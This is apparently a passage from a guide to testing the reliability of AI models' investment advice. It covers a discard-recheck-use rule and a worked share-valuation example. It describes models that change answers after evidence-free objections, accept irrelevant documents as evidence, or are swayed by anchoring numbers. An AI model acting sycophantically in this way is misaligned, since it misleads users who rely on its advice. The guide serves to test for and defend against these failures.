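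The test should place suggestions and corrections at the beginning and end of the prompt, and should include a document that doesn't apply, such as an invoice for another product. Without that document, a model could pass by accepting anything that looks like evidence. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) similarly found that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't show that it can tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Users usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can run the same test before choosing one and again after an update.

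### When to use, recheck or discard a recommendation

The rule below works best in order, because a serious failure at the first step makes the later checks unnecessary.

1. **Discard the recommendation** if the advice stays the same on both sides of a threshold that should reverse it, or if an irrelevant number changes it in repeated tests.
2. **Recheck it** if the current input lies inside the range of break-even values, if an important figure has no dated source, or if different wordings lead to different actions. Also recheck if the model changed its advice after an objection that contained no evidence.
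3. **Use it** if the important inputs are current, the calculation is right, and the whole range of reasonable estimates supports the same action. Check any input that changes quickly again just before acting.

Suppose a model values the share at $126 to $180 in sessions that leave out the price, and its advice switches from buying to not buying at a price consistent with those valuations. With a required upside of 20 per cent, the highest acceptable price is between $105 and $150, depending on the valuation. The model's advice to buy at $100 is therefore usable, and so is its advice not to buy at $180. At $130 the decision depends on which valuation is used, so the user should recheck the valuation.

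The model that values the share at $150 and then at $270 fails the first step. The user should also discard its original advice to buy at $100, since the model would have given that advice at any price. Its research may still be useful. The user can verify the earnings and growth figures it found, calculate a value from them and apply the 20 per cent rule without asking the model what to do.
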